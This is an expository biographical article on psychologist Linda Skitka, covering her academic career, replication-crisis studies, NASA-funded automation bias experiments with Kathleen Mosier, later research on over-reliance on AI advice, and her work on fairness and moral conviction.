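# Linda Skitka: career, automation bias research and work on moral conviction

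## Education, academic posts and standing in the profession

Linda J. Skitka is an American social psychologist and an emerita distinguished professor at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), where she taught from 1994 to 2022. She has worked mostly on politics, fairness and morality. Her research examines who people think deserves help, when they accept a decision they dislike, and what changes once they see a political question as a matter of right and wrong. In the 1990s she also held a NASA grant with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier to study the mistakes people make when a computer helps them decide.

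Skitka and Mosier studied automation bias, the use of an automated aid's cues in place of one's own vigilant search for and weighing of information. This bias can lead people to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, which is called an omission error. For example, a doctor might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the prescribing software raised no alert. It can also lead to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The same doctor might cancel a sound prescription because the software flagged it by mistake.

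In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments or performance to someone else. Moral conviction is a person's sense that their position on an issue rests on their core beliefs about right and wrong. Two voters may oppose a new casino equally strongly, one because of the traffic and the other because gambling seems wrong, but only the second holds the view as a moral conviction. Skitka explains on her home page that such convictions seem like facts that apply to everyone to the people who hold them. They are also harder to bargain over than other opinions, and they influence political behavior in ways that mere preferences do not.

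### Training and posts

Skitka earned her bachelor's degree in psychology at the University of Michigan and her master's and doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, according to UIC Today's *UIC psychologist to lead research organization*. She dates the degrees to 1983, 1986 and 1989 in her curriculum vitae. All three appear under Berkeley in the online text of the CV, most likely because a line for Michigan has dropped out. There is no good reason to doubt the university's account.

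Skitka's doctoral adviser was Philip Tetlock, according to her profile in Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of women who work on politics. Tetlock later became widely known for research on the accuracy of expert forecasts, but in the 1980s he was studying accountability. The earliest journal article in Skitka's CV, written with Tetlock and Richard Boettger in 1989, is about how people cope with having to justify themselves. Skitka and Tetlock later published together on how liberals and conservatives allocate public aid.

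From 1989 to 1994 Skitka was an assistant professor at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. She then moved to UIC, again as an assistant professor, and became an associate professor in 1996 and a full professor in 2003. She spent part of 2019 as a visiting professor at Flinders University in Australia. In 2020 UIC made her a Distinguished Professor in its College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, and she retired with emerita status in 2022.

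Edwardsville gave Skitka an award for undergraduate education every year from 1991 to 1993. UIC gave her its teaching excellence award in 1999 and named her graduate mentor of the year in 2009. The National Science Foundation supported her research for two decades. She lists eight of its grants on which she was principal investigator, beginning with a study of public reactions to victims of the 1993 Midwest flood and ending with one on revenge and public support for war after the September 11 attacks.

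Some web pages still present Skitka as a serving professor. Her Women Also Know Stuff profile, for example, credits her with "more than 23 years" at UIC, which dates the text to about 2017 or 2018. She has kept publishing in retirement, which she calls her "permanent sabbatical". In 2023 she published a commentary on whether psychologists need a definition of morality and, with Jeremy Frimer and several others, reported that incivility was rising among American politicians on Twitter. A 2024 article with former students and other colleagues examines how moral conviction relates to "moral foundations", broad values such as care and loyalty that one influential theory treats as the basis of moral judgment. She was also part of a large team that published a review in *Nature* of the behavioral evidence behind COVID-19 policy. In 2025 she published two articles with researchers she had worked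 with on an Australian grant about utopian thinking. They cover people's visions of an ideal society and the role of conspiracy beliefs in reactionary movements.

### Offices and awards

Skitka has led three scholarly societies. From 2006 to 2008 she was president of the International Society for Justice Research, whose members study how people judge what is fair. Immediately before that, she spent three years as an associate editor of the journal *Social Justice Research*.

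Skitka was president in 2018 of the Midwestern Psychological Association, which draws its members from all of psychology. The association first met in 1926, and its past presidents include B. F. Skinner and Harry Harlow, according to its *MPA History*. Her presidential address was on the social and political implications of moral conviction. Her home page dates the presidency to 2019, but her CV gives 2018, and the address appears in the program for the 2018 meeting, the association's *MPA 2018* (2018).

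In 2019 Skitka was president of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the largest organization of researchers in her field, and also led Division 8 of the American Psychological Association, which covers the same field. The society's presidency in effect lasts three years, since the president serves a year as president-elect beforehand and a year as past president afterwards. Skitka had been on the society's board since 2016.

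In 2016 the International Society of Political Psychology (ISPP) gave Skitka its Harold Lasswell Award, which is for "distinguished scientific contribution in the field of political psychology" (ISPP, 2025) and is named after one of the first scholars to apply psychology to the analysis of politics. The award is a more direct judgment on research than a presidency, which reflects a scholar's willingness to do administrative work as well as the regard of colleagues. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology also gave her its Distinguished Service Award in 2016, and in 2023 it added her to its Heritage Wall, which honors people for their impact on the field.

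Much of Skitka's professional service was to journals. Between 2003 and 2016 she was an associate editor of three, including the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's leading outlets. In 2008 she became a founding member and the chair of a consortium that four societies formed to launch *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, a journal of short reports. Two were general societies for social psychologists, in the United States and Europe, one was for experimental social psychologists, and one was for personality researchers. The consortium serves as the journal's governing board, and Skitka chaired it until 2012 and again from 2013 to 2016. In her biography she describes the journal as the field's major outlet for short reports.

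### Research on how psychologists work

While Skitka held these posts, social psychology was in a crisis of confidence. Researchers in other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results of well-known experiments, and many psychologists blamed "questionable research practices", such as reporting only the experiments that worked or collecting more data after looking at the results. Skitka and her UIC colleague Matt Motyl set out to measure how serious the field's problems were and whether it was improving.

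*The state of social and personality science* (Motyl, Demos and colleagues, 2017), on which Skitka is the last author, reports two studies. The first surveyed 1,166 social and personality psychologists, recruited through three professional societies and Twitter. Half thought the field was producing more dependable results than ten years earlier, according to Science News' *Whether psychology research is improving depends on whom you ask*. On average, respondents guessed that fewer than half of the findings from a decade before would replicate, and about half of recent ones. More than 70% said they were now less likely to use questionable practices. They often blamed past lapses on pressure to publish: 83% gave it as the reason for reporting only successful studies, 57% for presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, and 39% for dropping conditions from an experiment. The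 respondents chose to take part and were describing their own motives and intentions, so their answers are weak evidence of what psychologists do in the laboratory.

The second study was meant to supply that evidence. The team drew a random 30% of the articles in four leading journals from 2003–2004 and from 2013–2014, as described in UIC Today's *Study examines state of social, personality psychology research*. That came to more than 540 articles and 1,500 experiments. Coders read each article and picked out by hand the statistic that tested its main hypothesis, and the team then ran the results through several indices of reliability. (Skitka was an associate editor at one of the four journals during the later period.)

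One of these, the R-index, shows why the results were hard to interpret. It depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. If studies have an average power of 80%, at most about 80% of them should produce significant results. If 95% of the published ones do, the excess of 15 points suggests that failures have gone unpublished or that researchers have massaged their data. It also means the 80% figure is too high, so the index subtracts the excess from the apparent power, which gives .65. For the sampled articles, the R-index was .62 in 2003–2004 and .52 in 2013–2014, a fall that was not statistically significant. Sample sizes, however, had grown. Motyl and colleagues concluded that the older research might not be as bad as many feared and that the newer research showed "some improvement". The first conclusion is cautious enough, but the second relies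 on measures such as sample size and requires setting aside the fall in the R-index.

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, objected to the paper before it was in print. They had invented the p-curve, another of the tools the team used. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. If none of the effects in a set of studies are real, the significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and .05. If the effects are real, the values should bunch near zero. The method works only if the analyst enters the p-value for the hypothesis the study was designed to test, and the bloggers argued that the coders had often entered something else.

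The Data Colada bloggers started with selections the coders had rated "very easy" and judged the first eight to be wrong. In one case the coders had selected a manipulation check, a test of whether the experimental setup worked, with a p-value of about 10⁻³², when the result of interest had a p-value of .02. Such a mistake makes weak evidence look very strong. About 200 of the roughly 1,800 selections were omnibus tests, which check only whether any of several averages differ and so rarely match a researcher's actual prediction. One example came from a study of how satisfied Americans and others were with Osama bin Laden's death. The description fits a 2014 article that Skitka herself co-wrote, though the bloggers do not name it. Data Colada argued that the data in the paper it was criticizing could not support the paper's conclusions, but did not claim that the conclusions were false. It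 also disclosed that Nelson was working on a project with similar goals.

Motyl, Skitka and Alexander Demos posted a reply in May 2017. Fradera (2017), in *Is something rotten in the state of social psychology?*, reports that they conceded some points, attributed some of the disputed selections to differences of opinion, and defended their procedure and the amount of coding error they expected. They also announced a correction to the p-curve analysis, which Motyl said left the conclusion unchanged. The correction dealt with an incompatibility between their computer scripts and those on the p-curve website, so it did not answer the complaint about which statistics the coders had chosen. Skitka told Science News that the team had made good decisions and that "if we made an error, we'll go back and fix it."

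Ulrich Schimmack, the University of Toronto psychologist who devised the R-index, later reanalyzed the team's data with a newer method and estimated that 43% of the significant results would replicate if the studies were repeated exactly. In Replicability-Index's *Rotten to the Core II* (2021), he compared this with an estimate of 49% for a new set of highly cited articles by eminent social psychologists, which he and a student had coded themselves. Because the two figures were close, he concluded that bad coding had not inflated the first. This gives Motyl and Skitka some support, although the two samples contained different papers and a similar average does not show that the individual selections were right.

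Schimmack was much more pessimistic about the field than they were. He estimated that only 19% of all studies researchers had run, including unpublished ones, would have produced a significant result, with a wide margin of error from 6% to 36%. An earlier project that repeated social psychology experiments succeeded in 14 of 55 attempts, or about 25%. Given these figures, "not so bad" looks too generous. The 2017 paper's finding of publication bias has held up best, and its critics agree with it.

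Skitka has also studied whose work psychologists assign to graduate students. For *The Gender Gap* (2021), she and her co-authors Melton, Mueller and Wei asked a random sample of social and personality psychologists in the United States for their graduate syllabi and coded more than 3,400 papers listed in them. Women were first authors on less than 30% of the papers, and the researchers found no trend toward including more of their work since the 1980s.

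The team checked two fairly innocent explanations for the gap, and neither accounted for it. The syllabi favored recent work, so the gap doesn't come from assigning mostly classic papers from a time when fewer women published. Women had also written too large a share of the available papers for a shortage of their work to explain the difference. The gap therefore more likely arises in how instructors choose readings. The syllabi don't show why instructors choose as they do. An instructor might be biased against women's work, copy older reading lists, or pick the papers that are already cited most.

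## How the collaboration with Mosier and Burdick began

Skitka and Kathleen Mosier worked together at Berkeley several years before they published anything on automation. Their first joint project led to a 1989 chapter on how employees and their spouses feel about work and family life. They wrote it with Sheldon Zedeck, who studied the psychology of work, and Christina Maslach, best known for research on burnout. The four also gave talks together in 1989 and 1990 on what matters to people in their working lives and on job stress and health, according to Skitka's CV.

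Neither woman appears to have published an account of how their work moved from families to cockpits. The dates of papers, talks and grants show the order of events but not who proposed the project. Each woman's earlier work makes the partnership easier to understand.

### Mosier and the checklist study

Mosier had been a flight attendant for TWA, and she took her doctorate at Berkeley in industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work. She entered aviation research through an internship at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Fellow Profile*, she calls it "a revelation" to find that she could combine aviation with human factors, the study of how people work with machines. She has researched automation and decision making in aviation since 1990, according to IETI's short biography, *Prof. Dr. Kathleen Mosier*. She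 became a senior research scientist at Ames and later a professor at San Francisco State University.

In those years, researchers at Ames were studying what would happen when computers took over pilots' checklists. Accident investigators had cited misuse of checklists in several recent crashes, and an electronic version could at least keep track of skipped items. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) tested two designs in a NASA flight simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each item they completed, while the other marked items as complete automatically. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs, with a paper checklist for comparison. Degani and Palmer warned that a checklist that monitored everything for the crew might have a downside.

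Mosier joined them for a second paper, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), about an engine shutdown. It again compared two electronic checklists with paper, and also compared working from memory with working from the list. The three worried that crews would read the state of the aircraft off the checklist and stop looking at the aircraft's own instruments. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic, either with electronic checklists or by having crews work from memory, would discourage crews from gathering information and could lead to dangerous errors.

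In this study's best-known result, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*).

These percentages probably represent very few crews. The 1991 and 1992 papers share two authors and the same three-way comparison of checklists, so they most likely use data from the same simulation. If the researchers divided the twelve crews evenly, four used each checklist, and the percentages compare three crews out of four with one out of four. That difference could easily arise by chance. The study was a good reason to run larger experiments, but with groups that small it was weak evidence of how often automation misleads pilots.

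### Skitka and accountability

Skitka's contribution came from a different part of psychology, the study of accountability, which she had worked on with Tetlock as a graduate student. Earlier studies conflicted on how accountability affects people's thinking. In some, accountable people adopted a position their audience would like. In others they thought more carefully, and in still others they defended what they had already done.

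Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, argued that people show all three reactions, depending on the circumstances. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants learned that their answers would be confidential and untraceable. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of these, some knew nothing about the other person's views, some expected a consistent liberal and some expected a consistent conservative.

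The researchers also had some participants write down their private thoughts before rating the policies and others do so afterwards. Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity". A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. An answer that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. Higher scores required some explanation of how the competing considerations fit together.

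| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability produced clearly more complex thinking only when people had not yet taken a position and could not guess what their audience wanted to hear. Once they had committed themselves, expecting to explain their views made their thinking simpler, and they seemed to spend their effort on reasons why they were right. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2, below the score for plainly seeing two sides of a question.

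People who knew their audience's politics also shifted toward those views, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first. On a seven-point scale on which higher numbers were more liberal, participants who answered to no one averaged 4.8, those expecting a liberal 5.5, and those expecting a conservative 4.4. The researchers were surprised that people conformed only after they had time to think. They had assumed that people are "cognitive misers", who save mental effort where they can, and had expected conformity to be quick and almost automatic.

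In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew on the idea of the cognitive miser to explain automation bias. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, they saw the bias mainly as a way of saving effort and gave less weight to any belief that computers know best. The accountability experiment suggested a possible remedy, since pilots who expected to answer for how they made their decisions might check their instruments before following the computer's instructions. But it also suggested that accountability could just as well lead people to defend a choice they had already made.

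### The NASA grant

Skitka gave a talk at the human factors division of NASA Ames in 1993. The division funded a project called "Automation: Decision aid or decision maker?" from October 1, 1993 to September 30, 1997, with Skitka as principal investigator and Mosier as co-investigator. Skitka was at Edwardsville when the project began and took it with her to Chicago in 1994. Her CV gives only the year of the Ames talk, so the talk may have helped win the grant or may have come after it. She also spoke at Berkeley and Santa Cruz that year, so she had other reasons to be in the area.

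The project was a departure for Skitka, who lists no publications or talks on aviation or automation before 1993. Her main subject was public aid, and her National Science Foundation grant on the victims of the Midwest flood began two months after the NASA grant.

It therefore seems likely that the problem came from Mosier, who already worked at Ames and had published on it, and that the accountability experiments came from Skitka. Skitka's position as principal investigator is only weak evidence against this inference, because a grant to a university normally needs someone at the university to run it.

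In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes four years of work by her research group "in close collaboration with" Mosier. She starts from a worry similar to the one in the checklist study, that the automated aids industries were introducing to reduce human error might replace old errors with new ones. She applies it to nuclear power plants and medical diagnosis as well as aircraft.

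The report also helps explain how a social psychologist in Illinois could do this research. In 1989 Ames had developed a program that imitated some of the monitoring and tracking involved in flying a commercial aircraft. It ran on an ordinary personal computer with a joystick, so Skitka's group could test undergraduates in a small room on campus. The program left out most of what makes flying difficult, but it allowed the team to test far more people than a full flight simulator would have.

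Skitka's CV lists the grant number as NCC 2-237, but the final report lists it as NCC 2-986. One number may be an error, or NASA may have issued two agreements. The title and the four years are the same in both documents, so this was evidently a single project.

The first papers came out in 1994. Mosier, Skitka and K. J. Korte wrote a chapter on the cognitive and social psychology of how flight crews deal with automation. In October the team presented *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994) at the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. "Low fidelity" means the task was a simplified imitation of flying. The published version is one page long, but its title already combines Mosier's subject with Skitka's.

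Christopher Marchioro probably joined the project through Skitka, since he was working with her at the time on an unrelated study of arguments about who should be allowed to serve in the US military. Mosier and Skitka followed with two chapters, "Automation and accountability" in 1995 and the longer "Human decision makers and automated decision aids: Made for each other?" in 1996.

### Where the term came from

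Mosier wrote in her profile for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, "My collaborator and I coined the term 'automation bias.'" She did not name the collaborator there, but the biography from IETI identifies her as Skitka. The earliest use of the term in Skitka's CV is in the title of a talk the two gave in 1994 to the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, "Automation bias: When, where and why?"

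That date is consistent with Mosier's claim, but someone else may have used the term earlier. The idea was older than the talk. The 1992 checklist paper describes crews who rely on an automated display and stop gathering information for themselves. Later writers cite it as evidence of automation bias, though its abstract doesn't use the term.

The definition that caught on came a few years later, in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The study applied the term to errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut. In her final report to NASA, Skitka instead treated the bias as the cause of omission and commission errors. The report's usage is clearer, because a person can rely too much on an automated aid and, by luck, still make no mistake. Philosophers still start from the 1998 wording, as Jovchevski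 and colleagues did in 2026.

### Burdick and Heers

Mark Burdick joined the project after it had started. His name first appears in Skitka's CV in 1996, more than two years into the grant, and appears often from then on. He co-authored six conference presentations that year. One presented the automation research at a symposium on accountability that Tetlock, Skitka's old adviser, chaired with Jennifer Lerner.

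Burdick was also first author of two of the 1996 presentations and another in 1997, all about ways to reduce automation bias, such as accountability, goal setting and feedback on performance. The conference record for one of them, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), gives an affiliation with the University of Illinois in Chicago.

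By the end of the decade Burdick was in California. The 1999 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick lists him at the San Jose State University Foundation at Ames. Mosier had also worked at Ames through the foundation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press report on the article, says only that he was at Ames. He most likely began in Skitka's group and then moved to NASA's side of the collaboration, although it is unclear whether he was a student or an employee in Chicago.

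Susan Heers joined before Burdick but gets less attention, partly because her name is not on the later articles. She was first author of the 1994 flight-task paper and worked on four of the six presentations from 1996. She also co-wrote, with Mosier, Skitka and Burdick, the 1998 pilot study and a 1997 chapter on how pilots use cockpit automation.

The order of names on the journal articles suggests how the team divided the work. Mosier is listed first on the studies of professional pilots, published in 1998 and 2001. Skitka is listed first on the 1999 experiment with students and on two articles from 2000, one on accountability and one on whether a second crew member helps.

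## What the automation bias experiments found

In the team's best-known experiment, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people pay less attention when they have an automated aid. Skitka also describes the experiment in her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press the right button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. The eight flights included 100 of these events.

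Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, an on-screen panel that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It worked properly on 88 events, failed to announce six others, and on another six gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

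Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events on the same display, so the difficulty of spotting them can't explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. One student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

### Whether the aid helped overall

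Despite these errors, students with the aid did better over the whole session. The table shows the average number of correct responses. For the unannounced events, the researchers counted any response as correct, since it showed the student had noticed something.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
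| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

When the aid worked, students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it. They gave about two fewer on events the aid failed to announce and four fewer when its instructions were wrong, for a net gain of about five.

According to the abstract of the 1999 article, participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the session as a whole. Aviation Today also reported only the error rates, and its columnist thought they should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design.

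At these rates, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming students relied on it just as much. But counting correct responses weights all events equally, and in a real aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine could outweigh many small improvements.

Skitka writes in the NASA report that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but she also reports that they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which would make them 59% accurate. She may have used the wrong number, since 65% is the proportion of wrong instructions that students followed.

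The students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. The correlations in Skitka's table show that students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. In her discussion, Skitka mistakenly writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she calls the overall pattern "somewhat contradictory", though the correlations don't contradict each other.

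Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map also made more errors. The correlation was .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors. The students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had behaved rather than a belief that led to that behavior.

### Attempts to reduce the errors

The team's 2000 article on accountability reported that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors with the aid.

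Professional pilots were harder to influence. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because airline pilots already answer for their performance every working day. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But this came from an after-the-fact analysis, and these pilots may simply have been more careful people.

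The same pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. When a false fire message appeared, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. These false memories could explain how pilots broke their own rule without noticing.

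Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors.

Since airliners have two pilots, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested whether a second person would catch the errors. They had 144 students do the flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

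The researchers also told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group also had to check, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

Only teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. None of the interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

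A second crew member may still help. With 48 crews of each kind and large differences between crews, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic. But the result is evidence against the hope that adding a second crew member would largely solve the problem.

A companion study at NASA Ames, almost certainly the one the team published in 2001, tested crews of professional pilots. According to Skitka, the crews made the same kinds of errors. All the crews had two members, so the study could not show whether two-person crews did better than pilots flying alone.

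Skitka discussed the practical lessons with Aviation Today in 2000, saying, "Changing the context changes the opportunity for error." She had no quick solution, but suggested that the most immediate step was to point out the likely errors during training, the one measure that had worked in the crew experiment. She also rejected removing human judgment altogether, saying, "You cannot program for every possible contingency."

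### Why people follow wrong instructions

Omission errors are fairly easy to explain because people leave the monitoring to the aid and stop looking. Commission errors are harder to explain because a student who followed a wrong instruction might never have looked at the gauges, or might have seen them and believed the computer anyway. The flight task couldn't show which had happened, since the gauges were always on the screen and the computer recorded only what students did with the joystick and buttons.

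A better display might help prevent errors by people who don't look, but it would do little for people who look and then discount what they see. Skitka thought this discounting would be very hard to correct.

To separate the explanations, she gave students written scenarios that described both sources of information. In one, 70 students imagined being pilots who heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

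Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and -1 if it followed the gauges, so a person with no preference would average zero. The average was 0.01. Students generally followed the source with the higher stated reliability, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

Another 69 students imagined driving a car that might have lost its oil pressure, and 61 imagined supervising a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. In these scenarios, one source called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. The averages were again close to zero, at -0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor.

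Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other evidence, not because they discount it. On this view, omission and commission errors are both failures of vigilance.

The scenarios support this conclusion only indirectly. They removed the need to look for information, but they also removed the joystick and the competing tasks, and they included exact percentages, which encouraged students to calculate. Students also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the engine scenario, scores clustered around +0.33 and -0.33, so one group followed the computer about two-thirds of the time and another followed the gauges about as often. Some students may have discounted the gauges even though students on average did not.

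The car and reactor scenarios also suggested another explanation, a preference for action over inaction. Judging by Skitka's averages, students shut down the reactor in about 68% of cases when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges indicated they should. They were more willing to do so if inaction might release radiation, just as drivers were more willing to pull over in a safe neighborhood than in a dangerous one.

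In the flight task, the aid's wrong instructions always called for action, while the gauges usually called for none or for a different action. Some commission errors may therefore have come from a readiness to act rather than reliance on a computer. Skitka recommended testing this possibility in the same task.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in the team's 2000 accountability article, students who thought computers were better decision-makers than people made somewhat more commission errors, but that the researchers considered the link fairly weak.

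Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied the question more directly in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the computer recorded which ones each student had looked at.

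In their first experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its one wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was mistaken. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down.

The second experiment involved 88 students. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what the readings showed, which the researchers called "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly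 explain why he had followed it.

Poor memory probably does not explain the four who looked at the evidence but did not register it, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked. Eleven errors are too few to show how common each cause is, but ten of them involved a lack of attention. This largely supports Skitka's explanation, with the important correction that people can check the right evidence and still not take it in.

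Seeing the aid fail also made students more careful. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it make a mistake accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail earlier. But in Skitka's flight task, students kept following wrong instructions even though the aid failed repeatedly. One possible reason is that in the life-support task a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students could tell that the aid had misled them.

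Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, had already reviewed this research and work on complacency, the tendency to monitor automation poorly because it usually works. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and affects experts as well as beginners. They saw most automation bias as a similar attention problem, but thought excessive trust in the system also caused it. These explanations are compatible, since a person who trusts an aid too much has less reason to check other information.

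### Automation bias with current AI systems

Skitka does not appear to have commented publicly on today's AI systems. Other researchers have tested whether people over-rely on them, including in tasks where the AI offers a judgment rather than a simple alarm.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own view for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, about 7% of all 560. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

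The 7% rate is not comparable to the 65% in Skitka's flight task. Skitka counted only responses to wrong instructions, while the 7% is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI's advice was good.

Hiring is another example. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues found that biased recommendations from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, changed people's hiring decisions, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director-led study inspiring HR process changes* (2025). Errors are harder to identify in hiring than in a flight task because there is no perfectly accurate gauge of who the best candidate is. But people who follow a biased recommendation are not providing the independent check that employers may expect.

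Jovchevski and colleagues use findings like these to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. People show the weak form when they follow an automated cue without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and the strong form when they consider that evidence and follow the cue anyway. Skitka's explanation of commission errors describes the weak form, while the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates showed the strong form.

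The three philosophers argue that the two forms are wrong for different reasons. Weak automation bias can be negligent, because a doctor or pilot has a duty to check. Strong automation bias involves treating the system's judgment as more authoritative than one's own, which they argue undermines people's autonomy and their duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high.

One objection is that deferring to an AI may be rational for someone who is unsure of their own answer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the person feels. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that an AI was trained on too few people with irregular incomes but still follows its negative rating of such an applicant. The example is persuasive because the officer knows of a specific weakness in the system. When people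 don't know of such a weakness, and the AI is usually better than they are, it is much less clear that deferring to it is a bias.

The philosophers recommend reducing both forms by adding "epistemic friction", meaning design features that make people think about a recommendation before they accept it. Skitka's crew experiment suggests that mild friction will not be enough, since displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no measurable effect.

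## From judgments of fairness to moral conviction

Skitka's main line of research began when she and Tetlock, her doctoral adviser, asked who people think should get public aid when there isn't enough for everyone. In an experiment they published in 1992, participants decided who should receive the AIDS drug AZT, an organ transplant or low-income housing. Each program had 16 applicants, who differed in how urgently they needed help, how much good it would do, and whether they had brought the problem on themselves. Depending on how scarce the aid was, participants could help 3 applicants, 13, or as many as they liked.

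As Skitka and Tetlock (1993) later summarized the result in *Providing Public Assistance*, liberals and conservatives both refused to help people they considered responsible for their own trouble when aid was scarce. When there was enough for everyone, liberals helped all the applicants, while conservatives still turned down those they considered responsible.

### Explaining the political difference

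The 1993 article reports three studies of why this happens. In one, 166 students at Edwardsville and Berkeley divided an imaginary $100 million among eight health and social programs. Whatever they decided, the researchers told them they had given too little to the AZT program. The students could then vote to enlarge the budget or choose which patients to refuse, and about 58% voted to enlarge it. For half the students, a successful vote would cost $2 of their $3 pay. This cost did not explain the gap between liberals and conservatives, which is evidence against the idea that conservatives were just protecting their own money.

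Students who voted against a larger budget scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which Skitka and Tetlock used as their measure of conservatism. High scorers blamed AIDS patients more for their illness, and low scorers were more eager to avoid deciding who would go without. These two attitudes best explained the difference between the groups. But an authoritarianism scale is a poor measure of conservatism as a whole, and the other two studies added questions about political identity and values.

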